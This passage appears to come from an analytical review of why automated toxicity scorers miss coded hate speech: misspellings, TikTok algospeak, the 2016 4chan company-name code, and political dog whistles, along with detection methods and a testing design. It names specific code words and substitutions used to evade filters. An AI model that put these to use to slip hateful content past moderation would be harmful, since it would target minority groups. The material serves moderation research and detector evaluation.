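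Some coded words are new, so the classifier has no evidence about them. Others are familiar words that have changed their meaning, which is worse, because the classifier has plenty of evidence about them and that evidence is misleading. In the invented logistic regression above, a company name would have a weight near 0 after years of harmless use, so replacing "stupid" with one would lower the score as much as the misspelling did. Neither a spell-checker nor a byte-level model would help, since the word is already correctly spelt.

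Adding a coded word to a list causes harmless text to be flagged if the word's ordinary meaning is still in use. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, call this survival of the ordinary meaning "polysemy retention". They filtered 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words down to 19 everyday words, such as "snowflake", that have gained a derogatory sense and kept the ordinary one. A filter that blocks "snowflake" also blocks weather reports that use the word. Because the filtering was strict, the count of 19 is weak evidence of how common such words are. Each word also had to appear in American newspapers printed between 1770 and 1964, which excludes recent coinages.

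Franzese and colleagues cite earlier work in which hate-speech classifiers lost more than 10 to 15 per cent of their F1 on posts written long before or after their training data. More recent evidence is harder to interpret. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on those from 2022. The researchers attribute such declines to models' reliance on older word associations.

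Much of this fall in F1 probably occurred because hateful posts became a smaller share of the data. One model in the test labelled nothing hateful in any year, and its scores on the harmless posts imply that the hateful share dropped from about 50 to 29 per cent. F1 for a class falls when the class becomes rarer, even if the detector is as good as before, because false alarms make up more of what it flags. With its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.64 on the 2022 posts. By the same arithmetic, it missed roughly a fifth of hateful posts in both years. Its training data ran to October 2023, so the test does not show how a model copes with words coined after its training.

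Di Bonaventura and colleagues' second test comes closer to that question. It used 341 pairs of sentences, identical except that one had a recent coinage in place of a word with the same meaning, and checked whether each model classified the two sentences differently. Six of the 20 models did so for more than 10 per cent of the pairs, GPT-4o for 9 per cent and Perspective for 3 per cent. The coinages were general ones such as "doomscrolling", which were not designed to deceive a filter.

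### Company names as code words in 2016

In September 2016, Google announced that it was developing machine-learning tools against online abuse. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, responded on 22 September with a thread proposing "Operation Google", in which people would replace the names of ethnic groups with the names of technology companies. "Google" stood for Black people, "Skype" for Jews, "Yahoo" for Mexicans and "Bing" for Chinese people. The code soon expanded to include other groups and other everyday words, such as "butterfly" for gay people.

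The thread explained the code words, so nobody had to infer their meanings. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of 4chan's politics board, reports that the substitutes became part of the board's vocabulary. Use of the slurs they were meant to replace did not noticeably fall, so the board's users were posting the code words as well as the slurs. In a sample of 1 per cent of public tweets, the effect was smaller than press coverage had suggested.

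In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) tried to separate coded from ordinary uses. Over about a month, they collected tweets containing the known code words, and they labelled 1,048 as hateful and 951 as harmless. The harmless tweets included some from people who were actually calling their families on Skype and some from people who used the code to oppose it, such as someone warning a racist that everybody now knew what the words meant.

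They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of examples, to classify tweets by the common words they contained. It classified 79 per cent of the tweets correctly, missing 17 per cent of the hateful ones and flagging 25 per cent of the harmless ones. Those error rates would cause problems on a real platform. If one in twenty tweets mentioning Skype were hateful, only about 15 per cent of the tweets the classifier flagged would be hateful.

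The terms most strongly correlated with hateful tweets included "white", "war" and hashtags from that autumn's US election campaign. Context therefore helped to distinguish the two senses, but much of it was as specific to that period as the code words. Magu and colleagues also had to know the code words before they could collect any tweets, and they left finding new ones to later work.

### Recovering unknown code words from their contexts

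Magu and Luo (2018), in *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, searched for code words as if they knew only one, "Skypes". They selected 850 tweets that used it hatefully and looked for other possible code words. They kept only nouns and removed any that were openly negative, very general, very specific, or obviously connected to antisemitism.

Their method relies on code words being out of place. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Magu and Luo used embeddings trained on news articles, in which company names rarely occur near the vocabulary of racial hatred. The cosine distance between the vectors u and v of two words measures how unalike their usual contexts are:

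d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They linked words that occurred together in a tweet, recorded the distance on each link, and ranked the words by eigenvector centrality. This gives a word a high value if its neighbours have high values:

cᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ cⱼ

Here cᵢ is the centrality of word i, Aᵢⱼ describes its link to word j (0 if they never occur together), and λ is a constant. The measure suits this code because people who used one code word tended to use several in the same tweet.

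Ranked by frequency, "Google" came 10th, "Yahoo" 67th and "Bing" 195th. Ranking by centrality instead moved them to 1st, 3rd and 22nd. "Butterfly" rose from 459th but reached only 215th. The paper gives the average rise as 134 places, although its printed ranks give 121. Grouping closely linked words then returned ten candidates, six of which belonged to the code. Another was "commie", which the same users meant literally.

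Three of the ten codes Magu and Luo were looking for had no vector in the news embeddings, so the method could not find them. It also needed someone to supply the first code word and 850 hateful examples of it. Because all the codes came from one campaign, they occurred together far more often than unrelated codes would.

Zhu and colleagues' method starts from the plain words instead. A moderator supplies target keywords, such as the formal names of drugs, and a large collection of posts from the forum. The method uses a masked language model, which learns by predicting words that its trainers have blanked out of sentences. Zhu and colleagues gave BERT extra training on the forum's posts and then proceeded in three steps:

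1. Find every sentence that contains a target keyword and blank out the keyword.
2. Ask the model to fill each blank, and keep the sentence only if a target keyword is among its five likeliest answers. "Why is it so hard to find [blank]?" drops out because "jobs" or "gold" would fit equally well.
3. For each remaining sentence m, take the probability h that the model assigns to each word c in its vocabulary. Add up the probabilities for each word, w_c = Σₘ h_{c,m}, and rank the words by the total.

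If a word often fits where "heroin" or "marijuana" appeared, it is probably a name for a drug. A second program then estimates which keyword a euphemism stands for. It blanks out the euphemism, discards sentences that seem to be about something else, and predicts the missing keyword in the rest.

| Topic | Correct euphemisms in top 10 | Correct euphemisms in top 100 | Right meaning ranked first | Right meaning by chance |
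|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 5 | 36 | 20% | 3% |
| Weapons | 4 | 20 | 33% | 11% |
| Sexuality | 7 | 19 | 32% | 8% |

These results were better than those of every earlier method in the comparison, and they somewhat understate the method's usefulness. Zhu and colleagues examined ten supposed mistakes near the top of the drug list and judged only five to be real mistakes. Some of the others were euphemisms missing from the US Drug Enforcement Administration's reference list. A moderator could reasonably use such a ranking to decide what to investigate, but not to remove posts automatically.

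The method doesn't require any known code words, but the moderator must supply the plain names of whatever they are looking for. It can propose only words in BERT's vocabulary, which excludes phrases and many new spellings. It also did much worse in a preliminary trial on hate speech. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because "pot" always refers to the same drug, whereas people in their hate-speech data used slurs loosely and interchangeably with general swearwords, so many different words fitted the blank. New dog whistles, which have to pass as innocent in context, are even harder to discover.

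Zhu and colleagues also ran a small matched-pair test on Perspective, replacing keywords with euphemisms in 1,000 sentences per topic. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.52 for sexuality and from 0.21 to 0.18 for drugs, and hardly changed for weapons. Most sentences about drugs scored low even with the original keywords, which is correct if they demean nobody. A ban on drug sales is a different norm from a ban on toxicity, so a toxicity score is a poor way to enforce it even when nobody uses euphemisms.

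### What TikTok users say about algospeak

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators. They compiled 70 examples of algospeak, including "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bean" for "lesbian", and searched TikTok for people who used them. The interviewees were aged 19 to 32, mostly white and mostly American, and some had hundreds of thousands of followers.

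Most interviewees had received notices, which they considered unfair, that they had broken TikTok's rules. A sex educator used an emoji to avoid a violation for nudity or sexual activity, and a book reviewer disguised the word "murder" when discussing fiction. A queer creator who used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense wrote it in code because, the creator said, TikTok always removed videos containing it. Others believed that TikTok was quietly hiding their videos, a practice known as shadowbanning. A few interviewees doubted this, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

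The interviews are good evidence of why people use algospeak but weak evidence of how TikTok moderates videos, because the interviewees could only guess at that from what happened to their own. But people's beliefs about a filter change how they write just as much when those beliefs are false. Several interviewees resented having to dodge moderation and said it took time away from making good videos. The burden may also fall unevenly. In the Illinois News Bureau's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun argues that TikTok's practices disproportionately affect users who are already marginalised.

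Some of the interviewees expected TikTok to learn their codes, so they kept inventing new ones, moving from respelt words to emoji and then to gestures. "The platform learns," Klug told the trade website Journalism.co.uk in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. If so, each improvement in the filter gives people with harmless purposes another reason to change their wording, and the next set of training labels goes out of date sooner.

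### How quickly codes change

Researchers often assert that codes change quickly. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024) notes that fixed glossaries soon go out of date, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) warns that ageing word lists produce both misses and false alarms. Neither paper gives a rate for these changes. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tracked a set of codes from their first use and reported how long they lasted.

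*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) provides the nearest measurement, comparing the vocabulary of Chinese web text from year to year. Online gambling was the clearest case of rapid turnover. Its platform and brand names came and went, while its stock phrases persisted. Ordinary content was comparatively stable. Because brand names are not codes, the result suggests only that vocabulary can change much faster in some parts of the web than in others.

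Another kind of test measures how much turnover in coded language hurts detection, without measuring how fast the turnover happens. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) trained two conventional classifiers to recognise coded language in TikTok and Bluesky posts, never splitting posts collected with the same search term between training and testing. The classifiers labelled about 68 per cent of posts correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for always answering "not coded". Large language models did better. The conventional classifiers' low accuracy would be expected if they had mostly memorised particular codes.

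### Why a code is not evidence of harm

Firoozfar and colleagues label whether and how a post hides a meaning, deliberately leaving out the writer's purpose. Two annotators agreed closely on these labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) without having to decide whether any post was harmful. Even a perfect detector of coded language would therefore not show whether a post breaks the norm. For example, the 2016 code used ordinary words to convey racial hatred, while lesbians use the odd-looking spelling "le$bean" about themselves.

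Whether a code makes harm more likely is a matter of relative frequency. If C means that a post contains a code and H that it is harmful, then

odds(H | C) = odds(H) × Pr(C | H) / Pr(C | not H).

Suppose one post in twenty is harmful. If harmful and harmless posts contain coded language equally often, a post that contains it has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful. If harmful posts contain it twice as often, the chance rises to about 10 per cent, and a moderator who removed every coded post would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

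The ratio must differ between places. It was presumably high for "Skypes" as a plural noun on 4chan in October 2016, and it may be below 1 for "seggs" on TikTok. The interviews show that harmless use exists, but they can't be used to estimate the ratio, because Klug and colleagues chose people who used algospeak and excluded videos showing extremism or graphic violence.

A developer who treats codes as a sign of toxicity would repeat the mistake that made "I am a gay man" score as toxic, and would harm some of the same people. These people adopted the codes because they expected a filter to react to the plain words, and a filter that also reacted to the codes would push them towards new ones.

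## Why do dog whistles escape a scorer that reads one text at a time?

Most of the evidence that an expression is a dog whistle lies outside the text. A dog whistle is a familiar, correctly spelt expression in a sentence that makes ordinary sense, and most people who use the expression intend no second meaning. By contrast, a misspelt insult still has most of its original letters, and a new slang word for a drug appears in sentences about buying drugs. Philosophers and linguists disagree about how a dog whistle's second meaning reaches its intended audience, and their explanations differ in what information a classifier would need.

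### Messages that the audience notices and messages that it doesn't

*Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) sorts dog whistles by whether the target audience notices the second meaning and whether the speaker intends it. In an overt dog whistle, the target audience notices the second meaning. For example, in his 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard a platitude, but fundamentalist Christians use the phrase for the power of Christ. They could take Bush to be referring to Christ, or conclude from his vocabulary that he was one of them.

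A covert dog whistle works on people who don't notice it. Saul's main example is a 1988 campaign advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who raped a woman and stabbed a man while on leave from a Massachusetts prison. The advertisement showed Horton's photograph and never mentioned race. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that racially resentful voters were more likely to favour the elder George Bush the more they were exposed to it. This correlation began to weaken after Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist.

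Saul describes an experiment in which Hurwitz and Peffley (2005) asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons or on antipoverty programmes. Half read about "violent criminals" and the other half about "violent inner city criminals". People's racial attitudes predicted their answers only when the question included "inner city". Neither version contains an abusive word, so a toxicity classifier would probably give them similar scores.

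People also pass on dog whistles without meaning to. Most of the Horton advertisement's audience saw it when reporters replayed it in stories about negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles". At least one deployed chatbot has also produced a dog whistle.

On Saul's account, a covert dog whistle conveys no particular statement. It makes attitudes that people already hold more likely to influence a decision, and it stops working when they become aware of it. If she is right, raters who label a sentence by what it means have no hidden message to report. *A Simple Theory of Overt and Covert Dogwhistles* (2023) accepts Saul's distinction between overt and covert dog whistles but rejects her explanation of it.

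### Working out who is speaking

Only some hearers recover a dog whistle's second message. Henderson and McCready (2018), in *How dogwhistles work*, argue that they do so by using the speaker's choice of words to infer a persona, the kind of person the speaker is presenting themselves as. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, distinguishes two types. An identifying dog whistle only signals the persona, as "wonder-working power" marks the speaker as an evangelical. An enriching dog whistle also adds to the message. A hearer who recognises the persona behind "inner city" takes the speaker to mean Black neighbourhoods in particular.

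The inference follows Bayes' rule. If p is a persona and m is the message, then

P(p | m) ∝ P(p) P(m | p).

P(p) is the probability the hearer gave the persona before hearing the message, and P(m | p) is how likely the hearer thinks someone with that persona is to use those words. Two hearers can agree on P(p) but differ on P(m | p). McCready's example is "big pharma", which for most people just means large drug companies but is especially common among opponents of vaccines. Suppose two hearers both think there is a 5 per cent chance that a speaker opposes vaccines, and then the speaker says "big pharma". The first hearer believes that everybody uses the phrase equally often, so her estimate stays at 5 per cent. The second believes that opponents use it ten times as often as others, so his estimate rises to about 34 per cent.

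The second hearer knows more but would still usually be wrong to accuse the speaker. When Jill Stein, the Green Party's 2016 presidential candidate, used the phrase, people online accused her of opposing vaccines, although she had said she thought they worked.

McCready also explains why a speaker would choose a dog whistle. Speakers gain when hearers recognise a persona they like and lose when hearers recognise one they dislike, and a speaker adds up these gains and losses over the whole audience. Suppose 50 informed hearers each value the persona at +1 and 50 uninformed hearers each value it at −2. Counting only these reactions, an open declaration that convinces everyone is worth 50 − 100 = −50. A phrase with no second meaning leaves everyone 5 per cent confident that the speaker has the persona, so it is worth 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. The dog whistle raises confidence to 34 per cent among the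 informed half only, so it is worth about 17 − 5 = 12.

In these terms, a classifier trained on uninformed raters' labels corresponds to an uninformed hearer, and it must use the same prior P(p) for every speaker.

### Is the second meaning part of what is said?

The philosopher Jason Stanley argues that repeated association has given the American word "welfare" a second conventional meaning, that Black people are lazy, which accompanies every use and which the speaker can't cancel. If he were right, a word list would be a sound way to find dog whistles. Jennifer Saul objects that the word can be used without contempt. In her invented example, a Black speaker tells a Black left-wing audience that her mother was on welfare while earning an engineering degree.

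McCready adds two arguments against Stanley. First, people can fully understand what "welfare" means without knowing about the association, whereas someone who doesn't know that a slur is derogatory doesn't fully know its meaning. Second, a speaker who says that someone is on welfare can coherently claim to have nothing against social programmes, but a speaker who calls someone by a slur for Germans can't coherently claim to have nothing against Germans.

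Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, argues that code words have only their ordinary meaning and that the stereotype comes from the hearer. A speaker says that x is C, the hearer already believes that Cs are R, and so the hearer concludes that x is R. For example, if a politician says that people in inner cities don't work, a hearer who thinks of inner cities as Black concludes that Black people don't work.

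McCready replies that any phrase with the same literal meaning should then have the same effect, yet "downtown neighborhoods" does not work like "inner city". Khoo could answer that the two phrases don't call up the same beliefs, because people picture different places. But the objection shows that an account must explain why particular expressions become dog whistles. Henderson and McCready hold that an expression becomes one through its association with a kind of speaker. Their later book, *Signaling without Saying*, calls this social meaning, the sort of information an accent carries.

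Saul and McCready also disagree about overt dog whistles. Bush also made a point of opposing the Dred Scott ruling of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court held that no Black person could be a citizen. Opponents of abortion often compare that ruling with *Roe v. Wade*. Saul suggests that hearers might reason that everyone opposes Dred Scott, so the remark is irrelevant unless Bush means something else. McCready points out that the wrong hearers would reason this way, because the remark would seem irrelevant only to people who don't already know that opponents of abortion talk like this.

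Stanley puts the second meaning in the word itself. Khoo puts it in the hearer's beliefs, so the harm would depend on the audience and a text would have no single correct score. Henderson and McCready put it in what hearers know about speakers, so a classifier would need to know who is speaking and how different groups use the phrase. Saul accepts that overt dog whistles convey a message but denies that covert ones do. On the evidence above, Stanley's view is the least convincing of the four, and it is the only one that would suit a scorer that reads each text in isolation.

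### Plausible deniability

A speaker has plausible deniability if an innocent reading is credible enough that nobody can prove the speaker meant the other one. In 2014 the Republican congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular, of men not working". His colleague Barbara Lee called this a thinly veiled racial attack. Ryan answered that his remark was about poverty and the breakdown of families and had nothing to do with race.

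Khoo describes a theory of Mendelberg's in which code words also benefit the audience. Suppose a social norm forbids opposing a policy for reason F but allows opposing it for reason G, and a code word suggests both. Someone moved by F can then agree with the speaker while telling others, and perhaps themselves, that their reason is G.

In an experiment that fits the theory, White (2007) gave people versions of a news story in which a congressman defended food stamps as helping "African American", "inner city" or "poor" families, or just American families. Prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition only in the "inner city" version. Spelling correction can undo a misspelling because the plain word affects readers the same way as the altered one, but White's result suggests that replacing a dog whistle with its plain equivalent would change the effect.

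Deniability also makes it harder to obtain h(x), the verdict of informed judges. Even judges who know the code may be unable to tell from one sentence whether the writer was using it, so they would have to give a probability. A rule that requires proof of intent would let most dog whistles through.

### A glossary of 340 dog whistles

Much of the earlier research covered only a few dog whistles. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, with over 1,000 variant forms, from academic work, journalism, blogs and community wikis. Each entry gives the covert meaning, a sourced explanation, and a real example in context. The glossary is in English and mostly American, and its compilers were outsiders to nearly all the groups that use the terms.

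Each entry has a register, a persona and a type. The register is formal for 193 expressions, which a mainstream politician might use, and informal for 147, which began online. The persona is the identity that the expression signals, most often racist (76 entries), antisemitic (73), transphobic (73) or white supremacist (48). The type follows Henderson and McCready's distinction between expressions that only signal a persona and those that also add to the message. The first kind uses symbols, the in-group's names for itself, or shared cultural knowledge. The second kind names a concept, such as the policy slogan "law and order", or stands in for a group. Stand-ins may rely on a stereotype ("cosmopolitan"), sound, a person taken to represent the group, or an arbitrary choice, as with the company names of 2016.

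Mendelsohn and colleagues then asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, for the meanings of 480 forms, using 12 prompts for each. The model gave the covert meaning in 8.5 per cent of answers when the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor asked what the term "secretly" means, and in 54.3 per cent when it did both. At least one of the 12 prompts elicited the covert meaning for 80 per cent of the terms. GPT-3 could therefore explain many dog whistles, but rarely without a hint, and a moderator who doesn't suspect a word has no reason to give one. The model did better on formal terms (56 per cent) than on informal ones (29 per cent), and identified only 23 per cent of transphobic meanings.

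When asked to list dog whistles, GPT-3 produced 153 of the 340, including 69 per cent of the formal terms but only 13 per cent of the informal ones. The researchers also gave GPT-4 five real examples in context, and it explained "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner city" correctly. For a third, a phrase that sounds like a Nazi slogan, it flagged possible white supremacy but gave a made-up reason. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and five examples are too few to measure accuracy.

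### Rescoring hateful sentences with Perspective

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested Perspective on 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors. Each template has a gap for a group's name, as in "[group] are disgusting". The researchers filled the gaps with standard labels such as "Jewish" or "Black", slurs, or dog whistles such as "cosmopolitan" or "inner-city", producing 7,665 sentences.

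On average, the sentences with dog whistles scored lower than those with standard labels or slurs. This held for antisemitic, racist and transphobic terms, and for all three attributes tested: toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack. Mendelsohn and colleagues describe the coded sentences as "far less toxic" in Perspective's ratings and the difference as significant. They show the average scores only in charts and don't give the size of the drop in the text, so the experiment is better evidence that dog whistles lower the score than of how much they lower it.

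Perspective may have given the coded sentences low scores because they lacked the name of a group, rather than because it failed to detect the hidden meaning. It had learnt to associate the names of groups with toxicity, so removing "Jewish" from a sentence might lower its score whatever took its place. The results for slurs also suggest this, since sentences with slurs scored lower on average than the same sentences with standard labels, especially for antisemitic slurs. One anti-Black slur, however, almost always raised the score. Filling the same gaps with the name of an occupation would help to separate the two causes. If "accountants are disgusting" scored as low as the coded sentence, Perspective would be treating the dog whistle like the name of any group it does not associate with toxicity.

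The sentence pairs are also imperfectly matched. A reader who doesn't know the code would take a sentence calling thugs disgusting as a complaint about violent people, so the plain and coded versions are equally harmful only if the reader or the writer knows the second meaning. The templates are also openly hostile, whereas in real use, much of a dog whistle's value is that it lets the whole sentence stay polite, which gives a classifier even less evidence.

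### Separating coded from ordinary uses

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) addressed how to tell whether a particular use of a listed term is coded, which the glossary leaves open. They searched US Congressional records and 45 controversial Reddit forums for the glossary's terms and found over seven million matches.

The first test measured how well people and models recognise dog whistles without help. It used 100 sentences: 50 with a coded use, about 25 with an ordinary use of a listed term, and about 25 with no listed term. Crowd-workers correctly judged whether a sentence contained a dog whistle 67 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was right 85 per cent of the time without examples, and Google's Gemini 87 per cent with a few examples. When they had to define the dog whistle, accuracy fell to 47 per cent for the crowd-workers, 55 per cent for GPT-4 and 74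 per cent for Gemini. Crowd-workers supply many of the labels used to train classifiers, so their result matters at least as much as the models'.

In the second, easier task, the model received a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences that used the term, and had to pick out the coded uses. The researchers repeated the question several times and kept only verdicts that never changed. On 124 hand-labelled examples of 13 terms, this filtering raised GPT-4's precision, the share of sentences it marked as coded that really were, to about 96 per cent, but the model found fewer of the coded uses.

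Kruk and colleagues then ran the method on 100,000 of the matches. GPT-4 marked 16,550 as coded, covering 298 dog whistles, and these became the Silent Signals dataset. About 80 per cent come from Reddit and the rest from Congress. In a manual check of 400, 85.3 per cent were right, or 89.4 per cent counting terms used with a coded meaning that the glossary doesn't list. Precision was unsurprisingly lower than in the small test, which contained only examples on which two experienced annotators had agreed, and probably a larger share of coded uses.

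Most of the remaining errors were what Kruk and colleagues call referential speech, in which someone mentions a coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared the US "terrorist campaign" would become a war against Islam. Kruk and colleagues contrast this with a 2003 speech in which Senator Robert Byrd spoke of terrorists waiting to attack Americans at home, which they label an intentional Islamophobic dog whistle. A reader could reasonably think Byrd meant only terrorists. If specialists' labels can be doubted in this way, agreement with them is a limited measure of whether a model has classified the speaker's intent correctly.

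### Why listing the word fails

A detector's usefulness depends on how often people use a term in its coded sense. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that many terms in their glossary, such as "the Federal Reserve" and "bankers", may be more common in their ordinary sense than in their coded one.

Suppose that one use of a term in 200 is coded. If a platform removes every post that contains the term, it is right 0.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose that it uses a detector that reads the sentence, finds 90 per cent of coded uses and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Out of 20,000 uses:

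- 100 are coded, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 19,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 995 of them.

In this invented example, the detector is far better than the list, but only 90 of its 1,085 flags are right, or about 8 per cent. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45 per cent for half of its flags to be right. Its miss rate is only 10 per cent, so a detector can have a low miss rate even when nearly all its flags are wrong.

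The share of matches that are actually coded varies greatly from place to place. If the manual check is representative, about 14 per cent of the matches that Kruk and colleagues examined were coded, and perhaps more, since their method accepted more missed cases in exchange for precision. At that share, three quarters of the same detector's flags would be right. Most of their matches came from forums chosen because they were controversial, so a detector that performed well there could be nearly useless on a general news site.

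### Searching for unknown dog whistles

A detector that starts from a glossary can't find terms that nobody has listed. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, turned the search for new terms into a benchmark. A system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the other four fifths. The three collections are:

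- the Reddit posts from Silent Signals, all of which contain a dog whistle according to GPT-4;
- about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right;
- seven million tweets, one million of which contain a listed term.

The researchers' own method, EarShot, converts every post into a vector that represents its meaning. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, it finds the post closest in meaning, on the assumption that people who use one dog whistle write similar posts when they use another. One version (DIRECT) then prompts a language model to list the dog whistles in those neighbouring posts. The other (PREDICT) first discards neighbours that a hate-speech classifier or language model labels harmless, then extracts keywords from the rest.

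Sasse and colleagues report precision P, the share of proposed terms that are known dog whistles, and recall R, the share of the hidden terms that the system finds. They combine the two in a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, to save human reviewers from reading long lists of wrong guesses:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 P R / (0.25 P + R)

The table gives the best result of each kind as a percentage. In every case, the best earlier method used word embeddings, much as Magu and Luo had done.

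| Collection | Earlier methods, F₀.₅ | PREDICT: P / R / F₀.₅ | DIRECT: P / R / F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 14.9 / 13.5 / 14.6 | 20.3 / 56.3 / 23.3 |
| Gab | 1.9 | 14.8 / 1.7 / 5.7 | 3.0 / 13.6 / 3.5 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 10.0 / 1.5 / 4.6 | 0.9 / 60.3 / 1.2 |

PREDICT found about two of the roughly 140 hidden terms in the Twitter collection, the most realistic of the three. DIRECT found 60 per cent of them, but more than 99 per cent of the terms it proposed were wrong. Zhu and colleagues' blank-filling method, which had worked moderately well for drug names, scored no higher than 1.2 on any of the three collections.

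Precision is probably somewhat higher than measured, because a real dog whistle that is missing from the glossary counts as a mistake. Recall may be overstated, since the glossary could have been in the language models' training data. The models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show what a larger one could do.

EarShot missed emoji, recent terms such as "save women's sports", and expressions with many ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve". On Gab, PREDICT returned mostly explicit slurs, while the simpler word-embedding method found subtler terms. Sasse and colleagues attribute this to the hate-speech classifier, which kept only the most overt posts. If a dog whistle lowers a post's toxicity score, a search that first filters for toxic posts will miss that post.

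### What speaker, venue and history add

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much information from outside the text could help. In the invented example, the odds that a use is coded start at 1 to 199. The detector flags coded uses 18 times as often as ordinary ones (90 per cent against 5), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 199, a probability of about 8 per cent. Suppose that people who use the term in its coded sense are also 20 times as likely as other users to have a record of openly hateful posts. If the author of a flagged post has such a record, the odds rise to 360 to 199, or about 64 per cent. If the post is also on a forum where the odds of a coded use are five times as high, they rise to 1,800 to 199, or 90 per cent.

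Multiplying the ratios in the last step probably overstates the evidence, because it treats speaker and venue as independent. People with hateful records gather on the same forums, so the calculation partly counts one fact twice. No study described here has measured the real ratios. Kruk and colleagues recorded the speaker and party, or the Reddit forum, for every example in Silent Signals, but their detection tests gave the models only the sentence.

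The meaning of a phrase also depends on when it was written. The word "jogger" became a racist dog whistle in 2020, after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running, so a post from 2015 that contains it is almost certainly about jogging. Old dog whistles can also stop working. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced glossary terms through a century of Congressional speeches and compared the voting records of the people who used them. The speakers who mentioned Willie Horton in 1988 were very conservative, but those who mentioned him soon afterwards were more liberal, presumably because critics were now citing the advertisement about him as an example of racism. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes this kind of change as a life cycle, in which the benefit of using the expression trades off against how easily the speaker can deny it.

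Knowing who the speaker is can also prevent false alarms. The glossary includes "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person that antisemites have adopted, and "baby mama", which comes from African American English. A platform would have to record or guess its users' ethnicity, politics and past associations to tell a Jewish writer from an antisemite who uses the same sentence. These would include users who write in code to escape an authoritarian government.

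## How do you test whether a score has parted from the norm?

A coded text might score low because of the code, because the scorer would miss the same insult in plain words too, or because the text is harmless. A good test therefore compares texts that differ in one respect at a time, to show what changed the score.

### Comparing plain and coded harm

The test starts from matched pairs, such as "It's stupid and wrong" and the same sentence with "stuipd". The tester collects many pairs and follows these steps:

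1. Ask judges who know the code to rate how harmful each version is, say from 1 to 5, without showing them any scores. Different judges should rate the two versions, since anyone who has just read the plain sentence will see through the coded one.
2. Keep a pair only if its two ratings are close. The tester should decide beforehand what counts as close, because a handful of judges can easily fail to detect a real difference.
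3. Score both versions on the same day, in case the developer updates the model.
4. Work out the average fall in score over the n pairs, D = (1/n) Σᵢ [s(pᵢ) − s(cᵢ)], where pᵢ is the plain version and cᵢ the coded one.
5. Count the misses among the plain texts and among the coded texts, using the threshold that a platform would use. The difference is the rise in the miss rate.

The tester needs both results, since a large fall in score may cause no miss and a small one may cause many.

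### Adding harmless texts

Matched pairs show how much coded harm the scorer misses, but not whether it still separates harmful text from harmless text. To check this, the tester adds harmless texts, some plain and some with the same coding. If the code is a misspelling, the coded harmless texts contain the same kind of misspelling. If it is a dog whistle, they use the expression in its ordinary sense, as a report on bus routes might use "inner city".

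Suppose a tester collects 100 texts of each kind, and the scorer flags the following numbers:

| | Plain | Coded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 25 |
| Harmless | 5 | 20 |

When the texts are coded, the scorer's miss rate on harmful texts rises from 10 to 75 per cent, and it flags 20 of the harmless texts instead of 5. It flags harmful texts 85 percentage points more often than harmless ones in plain form, but only 5 points more often in coded form, so it is reacting to the form of the coded texts and hardly at all to their meaning. A lower threshold would probably catch more coded harm only by flagging nearly as many harmless texts. A tester who looked only at the harmful texts would miss this, and might conclude that the code makes everything look milder and that a lower threshold would fix the problem.

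If one text in twenty is harmful, a flag on a plain text multiplies the odds of harm by 18 (90/5) and raises the probability from 5 to 49 per cent. A flag on a coded text multiplies the odds by 1.25 (25/20) and raises the probability only to 6 per cent, which is of little use to a moderator.

With 100 texts of each kind, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The scorer may therefore be slightly able to tell harmful coded texts from harmless ones, or not able at all, but it is certainly much worse at this than it is with plain texts. The totals also don't show how individual pairs changed. At least 65 texts lost their flag when coded, and the number could be as high as 75 if ten others gained one.

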